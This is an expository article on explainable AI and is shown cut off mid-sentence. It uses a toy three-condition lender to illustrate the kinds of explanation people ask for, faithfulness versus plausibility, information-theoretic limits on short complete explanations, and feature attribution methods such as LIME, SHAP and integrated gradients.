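# The technical limits of AI explanations: which are feasible, which are useful, and what they cost

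## What people ask for when they ask an AI system to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) traces the term back about half a century to expert systems, programs that applied rules formulated by human specialists. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the field's present form to 2016, when DARPA, a research agency of the US military, launched a programme to explain systems that learn from data.

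An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, meant for a particular person with a particular purpose. An engineer looking for a fault, a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the system, and an applicant the system rejected may all ask for an explanation, but an account that helps one of them can be useless to the others.

### Why designers cannot read a model's reasons from its parameters

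In a conventional program, somebody wrote down the reasons for each decision. If a line of code refuses every applicant with a recorded default, anyone who reads the code knows why such an applicant failed. A trained model has no such line, because it is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The designers choose the form of the function, a collection of examples and a measure of error. A training program then adjusts the parameters in small steps until the error is low. Nobody picks the value of any single parameter, and nothing in the procedure makes a parameter stand for something a person would recognise, such as "has defaulted before". Modern large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, have hundreds of billions of parameters. Their designers can print every number and repeat every multiplication behind an output,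 but they usually cannot get from that arithmetic to a statement like "the default counted against this applicant".

Philosophers call this opacity. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* uses Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so a model can be opaque to a customer but clear to its engineer, or opaque now but clear in five years.

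Engineers often don't understand current systems either. According to *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Beisbart, 2026), even computer scientists struggle to understand why a system produces a certain output for a given input and why some models perform so well on new data. In a book chapter of the same year, Beisbart (2026) argues that Humphreys's notion captures only part of the problem, because researchers also lack informative descriptions of models at a level above the single step. A reader with a complete log of the arithmetic would know every step but still lack such a description.

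Opacity also differs by audience. According to Afroogh and colleagues, developers cannot interpret the computation, domain experts do not know what scientific basis (if any) the outputs have, and lay users have no common-sense grasp of the system at all. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) identifies eight sources of opacity, grouped as architectural, analytical and socio-technical, and recommends choosing the remedy by the source. That seems right, since better mathematics will not help a loan applicant if the lender keeps its model secret.

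### Four requests under one name

A toy lender makes the different requests easier to tell apart. It approves an applicant if at least two of these three statements are true:

- the applicant has a stable income ($x_1$);
- the applicant has no recorded default ($x_2$);
- the applicant has a long credit history ($x_3$).

Each $x_i$ is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the lender approves when $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \geq 2$. One applicant has a stable income, a recorded default and a short history, which gives (1, 0, 0). The sum is 1, so the lender refuses. No real credit model is this simple, but this one has only eight possible inputs, so anyone can check a proposed explanation against the rule by hand.

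The applicant might ask why the lender refused this application, which is a request for the grounds of one output. Someone else might ask how the lender decides in general, which is a question about the model as a whole. Asking what would have had to be different for an approval is a question about changes to the inputs. One can also ask whether the refusal was right, meaning whether this applicant would have repaid, but the rule doesn't contain the information needed to settle that.

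These four condense a longer list from *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), which treated an explanation as an answer to a question. Liao, Gruen and Miller listed the questions that existing methods could answer, then took the list to 20 design practitioners at IBM to find out what users actually asked. The final list has more than 50 questions in nine categories. "How" concerns the whole model and "why" a single output. Four categories concern changes: "why not", "what if", "how to be that" (what would produce a different output) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the output). "Performance" bears on whether to believe the output. The remaining two, the training data and what the output can be used for, belong in ordinary documentation.

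*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) groups people who ask for explanations by what they know and what they are trying to do. The table pairs each of the four groups with the requests that best fit its goals.

| Who asks | What they know | Main requests | What they want to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Much about the technology, little about the field of use | How does the model work as a whole? Why this output, when it is a mistake? | Find and repair faults |
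| Expert user, such as a doctor or banker | Much about the field, little about the technology | Is this output right? Why this output? | Follow the output or override it |
| Affected person | Usually little about either | Why this output? What would change it? | Understand the decision, contest it or get a different one |
| Auditor | Something about both | How does the model work as a whole? | Check fairness and compliance |

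The boundaries are loose. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor with a risk-assessment system, who wants an overview when first learning to use it and the reasons for a particular score when treating a particular patient. Some questions fall outside the table, and an account of the computation does not answer them. *Information That Matters* (2024) collected questions from people affected by algorithmic decisions, including who is responsible for deploying the system and whether deploying it is right.

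Of the four requests, "is it right?" is the one people most easily confuse with "why?". An account of why the toy lender refused an applicant can be exact even if the applicant would have repaid the loan in full. People can also have good grounds for trusting an output that nobody can explain. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction of them are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies belief in the next prediction. A biologist who only needs the shape may not need an explanation.

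### Faithful, plausible, interpretable

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation is interpretable if its reader can follow it, and a model is interpretable if a person can follow its computation directly, as with the toy lender. The vocabulary is not standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the ease of following an explanation "readability". Later work widely adopts their separation of faithfulness from plausibility.

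An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

An explanation can be faithful to a model's internal state without being understandable to people. For example, some researchers train one model to describe a language model's internal state in words and a second model to rebuild the state from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two models could settle on a private code, in which ordinary words stand for directions in the space of internal states. The text would then map the state perfectly, but no human could read it. This is a possibility, not a finding. A printout of every parameter and every step would be much the same, faithful but unreadable.

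*Plausible only.* *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnosis with an explanation full of technical terms. A lay reader may find it convincing, while a doctor recognises faulty reasoning or invented content. If the model never used the findings the explanation cites, the explanation convinces the lay reader but does nothing else for them.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of an explanation that is only interpretable. They imagine a system that explains its verdicts on texts with a heat map, a coloured overlay meant to mark the words that mattered. Whenever the verdict is wrong, the overlay marks random punctuation. Anyone can see which marks are coloured, but they would not be convincing as reasons, and by design they have no connection with the computation.

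When the imaginary system's verdict is correct, the overlay marks random content words, which look like better reasons. Users who trust the better-looking overlays will therefore make better decisions, even though every overlay misrepresents how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

They most fear explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A developer can easily build a system that invites this mistake by training a separate text generator on human-written explanations. The generator will learn to produce similar text, with no guarantee that the text has anything to do with the prediction.

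Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means the two will diverge on some inputs. They want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree and to allow that a method may be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs but not others. Afroogh and colleagues go further, arguing that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would equal the model, and the model would then not have been opaque in the first place. This is a serious problem for an explanation meant to stand in for a whole model, but less so for a statement about a single decision, which can leave out most of the model and still be exactly true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical standard, which is that people who have read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's outputs for similar inputs than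 people who haven't.

Official guidance draws some of the same lines. In September 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for systems that have to be explainable, while accepting that not every system does. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, name and define them as follows:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
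- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand what it supplies.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The "explanation" principle sets no standard of quality, so a system that attached the same irrelevant sentence to every decision could arguably meet it. "Meaningful" corresponds roughly to interpretability and "explanation accuracy" to faithfulness. The principles sensibly omit plausibility, since requiring explanations to be convincing would reward those that mislead the person judging them. "Knowledge limits" relates to whether an output is right. For example, a bird-species classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it finds no bird.

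NIST also acknowledges a tension between an explanation's accuracy and its meaningfulness. For example, a professor of neuroscience will explain a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, more simply to a student, and differently again to friends and parents. The simpler explanations are easier to understand but describe the finding less completely.

### Feasible and purposeful

An explanation is feasible if someone can make it as faithful as required at an acceptable cost. It is useful if it lets the recipient do something they could not do without it.

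How faithful an explanation must be depends on the request. Liao and Varshney observe that diagnosing a fault precisely may require a full causal chain, while approximate rules can be enough for someone who only wants to predict what the system will do next. The computation and access needed also vary. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that methods which score each input's contribution take so much computation that they scale poorly to the largest language models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for studying a model's internals need direct access to its parameters and internal values. The owners of many of the most capable models do not give outsiders that access. NIST also warns that a series of explanations, each harmless alone, can together expose an owner's proprietary details.

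Orgad and colleagues put the purpose test well when they say interpretability research should lead to decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". Herrewijnen and colleagues add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The punctuation heat map suggests this is slightly too strong, because it does give users a signal that the output may be wrong. But that signal is useful only as long as nice-looking overlays happen to accompany correct verdicts, and a developer who tried to repair the model from the same overlays would be relying on a false account of how it works.

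Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn the purpose test into a calculation. Someone must choose an action $a$ without knowing the true state of the world $s$, and receives a payoff $u(a,s)$. An ideal agent, who knows how the available information and the states go together, can expect

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid V=v\right]\right]$$

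after seeing information $V$, and $R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$ with no information beyond the prior odds. The difference is what the information is worth. Now let $X$ be the inputs, $\hat{Y}$ the model's output and $Z$ an explanation computed from the two. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

An explanation does not help an ideal agent, because it only rearranges information the agent already has. If explanations help people, it is because people cannot extract all the information in the inputs on their own.

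The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much explanations can help. If the inputs include everything the model and the person can see, no explanation can raise the expected payoff above $R_X$, so the gain over deciding without any information about the case is at most $R_X - R_\varnothing$. Guo and colleagues calculate this limit for a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for one that does not and 0.5 for no biopsy. On a set of hospital records and chest X-rays, the limit was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without information, so there was room for explanations to help. If the limit had been close to zero, designing an explanation for that decision would have had little point.

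People can still learn something new from an explanation, because the proof concerns an ideal agent who already knows how inputs, outputs and states of the world are related. The toy lender's applicant knows about the income, the default and the short history, but not how the lender combines them, so even a plain statement of the rule would be new information to them.

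## Whether a short explanation can describe a whole model

The most ambitious request in the previous section is for a text that a person can read and that specifies what the model would do with any input. For the toy lender, "approve if at least two of the three statements are true" is such a text, because it covers all eight possible applicants. A simple count shows that most possible larger models have no short description.

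### Counting models and texts

A model that gives a yes-or-no answer based on $n$ yes-or-no inputs can receive $2^n$ combinations of inputs. It can answer yes or no to each combination, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible models. With three inputs, there are 256 possible models, and the toy lender is the one whose answers, listed from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), are 00010111. With twenty inputs, there are 1,048,576 combinations and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible models.

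There are far fewer short texts than models. Fewer than $2^m$ texts are shorter than $m$ bits, and each can describe at most one model. So fewer than one in a thousand of the 20-input models has a description more than ten bits shorter than the complete list of its answers. This limit applies to any notation in which each text describes at most one model. The complete list for a 20-input model takes 1,048,576 bits, or about 44 pages at 3,000 bytes a page. With 30 inputs, it takes almost 45,000 pages.

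Counting the possible models doesn't show whether a particular trained model has a short description, because nobody picks a model at random from all the possible ones. For example, one sentence can completely describe a lender's rule that approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 20 conditions, even though the full list of its answers is as long as any other rule's.

### The shortest program

Discussing a particular model requires a measure of complexity for a single object, and the usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines it as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then stops. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its own length, for the same reason that most 20-input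 models have no short description. A compiler of fixed length can translate one programming language into another, so switching languages changes the complexity by at most a constant. That constant matters little for long strings, but it dominates the measurement for something as small as the toy lender.

The complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the model's output for every input. A complete explanation that is precise enough for a machine to follow becomes such a program when combined with a fixed interpreter, so it can't be shorter than the model's complexity by more than the length of the interpreter. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a perfect explanation would equal the model. This limit makes their argument a little more exact, since the shortest program for the model could be much shorter than its file of parameters.

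Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string, meaning the length of its shortest description. A compression tool such as gzip gives an upper estimate, but there is no general way to tell how close it is. So an engineer who searches for a short description of a model and fails hasn't shown that none exists.

### A limit that comes from the task

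A model might also be more complicated than its task requires, in which case a simpler one could do the same job and have a shorter explanation. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) addresses this possibility by considering the complexity of the task instead of the model. It proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Earlier impossibility proofs covered particular forms of explanation, such as scores for each input, but this one applies to any text. The result depends heavily on how the paper defines the four conditions mathematically.

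A model's **performance** is measured by its expected log perplexity, where lower is better. If the model gives the correct output $y$ the probability $Q(y \mid x)$ after seeing input $x$, its perplexity is $1/Q(y \mid x)$. For example, a probability of one in eight gives a perplexity of 8, or a log perplexity of 3 bits.

An explanation is **completely faithful** if an interpretation program, fixed in advance, can use it to calculate the probability that the model gives to any output, to any requested precision. Suzuki and Wang require this because giving each model a serial number would also tell the models apart without explaining any of them.

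Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability, so Suzuki and Wang use only one of its requirements, that the explanation be short. If no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either. They calculate that a person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with a billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, usually takes up 16 billion bits. Its parameter file is a completely faithful explanation, but it would take four years to read.

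**Complexity of the task.** The conditional complexity $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. Suzuki and Wang measure a task's complexity by the expected value of $C(y \mid x)$ over the inputs and correct outputs that occur. The complexity of the whole rule linking inputs to outputs doesn't work as a measure, because moving a tiny amount of probability onto a single very complicated output can make the rule arbitrarily complex. A simple model that ignores this change still performs almost perfectly and has a short explanation.

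Write $\ell(e_x)$ for the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to input $x$. The theorem is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log Q(Y \mid X)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(e_X) + 2\log(\ell(e_X)+1)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[C(Y \mid X)\right] + c,$$

where $c$ is a negative constant that does not depend on the model or the task. Log perplexity and explanation length must together make up the complexity of the task, apart from the constant and a logarithmic term.

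The proof uses data compression. With a completely faithful explanation of the model's response to $x$, a program can calculate the probability of every possible output. It can then give likelier outputs shorter codes, so that the correct output $y$ gets a code of about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation and this code together form a program that produces $y$ from $x$, and by definition no such program is shorter than $C(y \mid x)$. A better model makes the code shorter, which raises the lower bound on the explanation's length.

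The theorem is about explanations of a model's response to a single input. It also applies to explanations of the whole model, because anyone with such an explanation and the input can work out the same probabilities.

### What the theorem rules out in practice

A program can always produce an output $y$ by quoting it, so $C(y \mid x)$ is at most the length of $y$ plus a constant. A loan decision is one bit long, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the lender's rule is. The theorem therefore rules out nothing of interest about explanations of a single decision.

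A chatbot's answer is longer, but a 500-word answer still has only about 2,800 characters, or some 20,000 bits at seven bits a character. Ignoring constants, the theorem can never require an explanation of the response to one prompt to be longer than the response itself, which here is less than a page and easy for a person to read.

The theorem gives a stronger limit when applied to many cases at once. Suppose a single input contains 10,000 unrelated questions and the output contains all the answers. The theorem still covers this task, and the task's complexity could run to thousands of pages. An explanation of the whole chatbot can also explain its answers to the batch with one more instruction, "do this for each question in turn". So if the chatbot answers well, its explanation must be long enough to account for all 10,000 answers together. For the lender, if we treat all 1,048,576 combinations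 of 20 inputs as one batch, the theorem gives roughly the same limit as the count at the start of this section.

Complex data can still have a short explanation. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but "heads and tails are equally likely every time" completely explains the best possible model for predicting them. That model's log perplexity is 10,000 bits, which already satisfies the inequality. A shop's chatbot that has to give 10,000 prices is different. Each question has one correct answer, so a good model can bring its log perplexity close to zero. But nobody can derive the prices from the questions, so the chatbot must have stored them in some form, and a completely faithful explanation must contain them too.

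The two cases differ in entropy, the lowest expected log perplexity that any model can reach on a task, which is high for coin tosses and zero for the shop's prices. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) gives the standard result that the expected complexity of an outcome equals its entropy, up to a constant that depends on the length of a program for the probabilities. When that program is short, as it is for the coin, perplexity accounts for nearly all the complexity, and the theorem requires almost nothing of the explanation. When the program is long, the expected complexity can be much higher than the entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a source that sends only two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, but both messages can be arbitrarily complex.

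Suzuki and Wang recognise that their inequality would imply nothing about explanations if entropy replaced complexity. It therefore limits explanations of real systems only if language and images resemble the price list more than the coin. Suzuki and Wang offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody can compute the relevant complexity. They point out that programs did not generate good text until large language models arrived, which would be odd if a short program could do it. This is weak evidence at best, because people may have missed the short program. The price list seems a better reason to accept the hypothesis, because a chatbot that answers questions about millions of unrelated facts must contain those facts, and a complete account of its behaviour must include them.

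### Whether an explanation has to be short

Suzuki and Wang assume that no very long text is interpretable. They consider the objection that a long text can be easy to follow if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They answer that a one-line program prints that text, so a short explanation would exist, which the theorem rules out.

Repetitive content can be summarized briefly, but a city's telephone directory can't be compressed to a page. People can still use it because the entries are in alphabetical order and each makes sense on its own. Large computer programs are similar. No engineer reads several million lines of code from beginning to end, but engineers can use file names and comments to find the part they need. A parameter file is useless to a reader partly because it is long and partly because it has no such order.

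A long but searchable explanation would satisfy many of the people who ask for one. A developer could look up the part responsible for a faulty output. An auditor who wanted to know whether the lender ever uses an applicant's postcode could have a program check every entry. The auditor could not hold the entire explanation in mind. The theorem gives good reason to think that nobody will ever do that for a capable chatbot, but much less reason to think that nobody could consult a complete explanation.

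A short explanation is not necessarily interpretable either. The definition of complete faithfulness sets no limit on how long the interpretation program may run, so a one-page explanation could take a computer years to interpret. Suzuki and Wang list this missing limit among the shortcomings of their work.

### How much error a simpler explanation must have

Suzuki and Wang consider only perfect explanations, and leave the limits on imperfect ones to future work. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, takes up imperfect explanations directly. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that imitates the model $f$, and asks for the smallest error possible at a given complexity $k$:

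$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g)\,\leq\,k} \mathcal{E}(f,g).$$

Here $K(g)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the explanation, and $\mathcal{E}$ is either the average disagreement with the model or the worst disagreement on any input. The smallest error never rises as $k$ grows, and it reaches zero when $k$ equals the complexity of the model.

Rao's central theorem is that any explanation noticeably simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows from the definition, since an explanation that agreed everywhere would be a shorter program for the model. But the two may differ on only one input. For a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a simplified account could be correct for 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 combinations, and few people would object to it.

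Rao derives a larger error for models picked at random. The proof shows that an explanation up to about 18% as long as the list of the model's answers will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the combinations. For nearly all 20-input models, this applies to any explanation shorter than about eight pages. Rao claims the same result for explanations almost as long as the list, but that cannot be right, because copying the first 60% of the answers and guessing "no" for the rest would get only about 20% of the combinations wrong. Trained models are also not random, so the result is little evidence about any one of them.

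Rao also considers models whose inputs and outputs are numbers and whose output changes only gradually. One can explain such a model by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and recording one output for each. Suppose that each input runs from 0 to 1, that the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and that the explanation may be off by 0.05. Then 225 cubes are enough for two inputs, and about $10^{15}$ are enough for ten. These figures are upper limits. Rao also claims a lower limit for every model of this kind, but a model that always gives the same output is an exception, since a single number explains it.

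A short explanation is more likely to be possible if it only has to be accurate for inputs that occur, because real data often fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. In Rao's example, a model has 1,000 inputs but the data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, so the number of cubes grows with the 10th power of the precision instead of the 1,000th.

Both papers rely on the fact that a complete and precise explanation is a program, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does the same job. A weakness of both is that nobody can calculate this limit for an actual model. Rao attributes the length of the explanation to the complexity of the model, which a better design might reduce. Suzuki and Wang attribute it to the complexity of the task, so the only way to get a shorter explanation is to accept a model that performs worse.

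### Explanations that remain possible

A short statement about a model can still be exactly true. For example, "A clean record never turns an approval into a refusal" is true for all eight of the toy lender's possible applicants, although it isn't enough to work out the lender's rule. Neither theorem applies to such a statement, because it isn't meant to reproduce every output.

A statement can also be complete for a small group of inputs. Among applicants with a stable income and a recorded default, the toy lender approves exactly those with a long credit history. Rao shows that local explanations like this one are never harder to find than global ones of the same accuracy, since an explanation that works everywhere also works locally. Rao also claims that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size, but this claim is less secure. The proof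 holds when the neighbourhood is so small that one constant output is accurate enough throughout. The explanation then tells an applicant only that similar people get about the same result. In a larger neighbourhood, the explanation would have to describe how the output varies, which the program in Rao's proof does not do.

The remaining option is to give an approximation and state its error. "The lender approves people with a stable income" is right about six of the eight possible applicants, an error rate of 25%. That may be good enough for someone who wants to forecast the lender's decisions. But it doesn't help the refused applicant from the previous section, who is one of the two exceptions.

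### What follows for regulation

Suzuki and Wang conclude that governments and companies should design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful, and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They make an exception for cases where a simpler and weaker model is acceptable. Rao similarly concludes that no set of rules can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once, so a regulator would have to limit the complexity of models, tolerate some error or give up on human understanding.

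But hardly anyone asks for complete faithfulness in this sense. None of the four groups in the previous section needs a text that specifies the probability of every possible output, and a short statement about one decision can meet NIST's accuracy principle. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may contradict itself by requiring both accuracy and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, but "enough" transparency does not require an explanation with zero error. Rao's criticism is fair only against a rule that requires "full explainability" and sets no acceptable level of error.

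Suzuki and Wang tell institutions to expect that explanations "will continue to be unfaithful", which blurs the difference between an incomplete explanation and a false one. Their proof shows only that a short explanation of a capable model must leave something out. It does not excuse a lender that gives an applicant a false reason, since a short, true reason was available.

Rao's most practical proposal is that a regulation should state its purpose and specify which inputs the explanation must cover, what form it may take, how complex it may be and how much error is tolerable. A regulator might ask a lender for a list of at most ten rules that reproduces 99% of last year's decisions. In principle, a computer can check every such list over yes-or-no inputs to see whether one meets the standard, even though no one can compute the shortest program for the lender's model.

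## Scoring each input's contribution to a decision

The most widely used explanations of single decisions are feature attributions, which give every input (or "feature") a score for its contribution to the output. For a refused loan, an attribution might give a recorded default a large negative score and a stable income a small positive one.

The toy lender's rule refuses the applicant with a stable income, a recorded default and a short history, but it doesn't determine how much of the refusal is due to the default. Each attribution method first needs a definition of that share, and different definitions give different scores.

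### LIME: a linear formula for the neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME approximates the model with a linear formula that only has to be accurate near the input being explained. It requires running the model on chosen inputs, but not access to the model's parameters.

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of copies with randomly chosen parts removed and runs the model $f$ on each copy $z$. Finally, it looks for the linear formula $g$, using no more than a set number of parts, that minimises

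$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, so similar copies get more weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

The size of the neighbourhood can change the explanation even when the lender and the applicant stay the same. If we fit a formula to the toy lender using only the refused applicant and the three possible applicants who differ from them in one statement, we get $g = x_2 + x_3$, which gives income a score of 0. If we instead give all eight possible applicants equal weight, the best formula is $g = -\tfrac14 + \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)$, and income scores as high as the other two inputs.

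LIME can still be very useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right about 94% of the held-out test messages. LIME revealed a problem that this accuracy figure did not. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were in the atheism class.

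If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user. But a good fit doesn't show which scores are right. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of grouping numerical inputs into bins and found that LIME's fit stayed almost constant while its scores changed.

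### Shapley values: an average over all orders

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in winnings when they join. Since that change depends on who has already joined, the rule averages it over all possible joining orders.

To apply the rule to a model, treat the inputs as players and the model's expected output as the winnings. An input "joins" when we set it to the applicant's value. Until then, its value comes from a baseline, which is a reference input or a population of them. If $v(S)$ is the expected output once the inputs in the set $S$ have joined, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

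$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Take as the baseline a population in which each of the lender's three statements is independently true half the time. The lender approves half of these people. There are six orders in which the applicant's three values can join:

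- Income joins first in two orders and raises the chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4.
- It joins second in two orders, after either the default or the short history, and raises the chance from 1/4 to 1/2.
- It joins last in two orders, when the other two values have already brought the chance down to 0, and changes nothing.

The average is $(4\times\tfrac14+2\times 0)/6=+\tfrac16$. The default lowers the chance by 1/4 when it joins first or second and by 1/2 when it joins last, so its average is $-\tfrac13$. The short history has the same role in the rule, so it gets the same score. The three scores add up to $\tfrac16-\tfrac13-\tfrac13=-\tfrac12$, which is this applicant's result (0) minus the population's approval rate (1/2).

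Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the resulting scores SHAP values (for Shapley additive explanations). They proved that no other additive scores have all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the baseline output and the scores add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

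LIME's usual weights don't guarantee these properties. For example, the second formula above gives the refused applicant 1/4, although the lender's output is 0. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of weights that makes LIME's regression return the Shapley values, and called this version Kernel SHAP.

### The baseline is part of the answer

The uniqueness proof takes $v$ as given, and $v$ depends on the baseline. The table gives the same applicant's Shapley values against four baselines.

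| Baseline | Baseline output | Income | Default | Short history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, each statement true half the time | 1/2 | +1/6 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Applicant with all three statements true | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Applicant with a clean record and long history but no stable income | 1 | +1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| Applicant with none of the statements true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

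Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "Your income counted in your favour." This is true if the baseline is the population, but false if the baseline is the applicant for whom all three statements are true. That person also has a stable income, so income cannot explain any of the difference between them. All four rows are correct calculations about the same refusal, so the applicant cannot tell what the scores mean unless the letter also gives the baseline.

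Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. One assumption is how to fill in the inputs that have not been added yet. The marginal version draws their values from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the applicant's known values. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but can differ a lot when the inputs are correlated.

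A hypothetical lender approves everyone with a stable income and ignores postcodes. Half the people in its town have a stable income and live in the north, and the other half have no stable income and live in the south. For an approved northerner, the marginal version gives income a score of 1/2 and postcode a score of 0. The conditional version gives each 1/4, because the postcode reveals the income. The marginal version suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes, but it runs the model on people who do not exist, such as southerners with a stable income, and the model may behave strangely on them.

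### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. Gradients take little computation in a neural network, but they can miss an important input. If a model's output rises with income up to £50,000 and then stays flat, the gradient for someone who earns £80,000 is zero, even though their income raised the output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

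$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The toy lender has no useful gradient, because its output jumps from 0 to 1. We can smooth it by letting $p_i$ be the probability that statement $i$ is true, which makes the chance of approval $p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3$. Integrated gradients from (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to the applicant are +1/6, −1/3 and −1/3, and from (1, 1, 1) they are 0, −1/2 and −1/2. These match the Shapley values because of the form of this function. The two methods can differ on other models.

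These scores also depend on the baseline. With an all-black baseline, a common choice for images, the factor $x_i-x_i'$ gives every black pixel a score of zero, even the pixels that make up a black cat.

The original argument that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain axioms had counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. This is a good defence against the charge that the formula is arbitrary. But the axioms are rules about scores, and someone who accepts them all still needs to know how to interpret the scores as information about the model.

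### What the scores do not tell about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that, in general, a positive score for income doesn't imply that a higher income would help, and a score of zero doesn't imply that income doesn't matter, though many people would draw those conclusions. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

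A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

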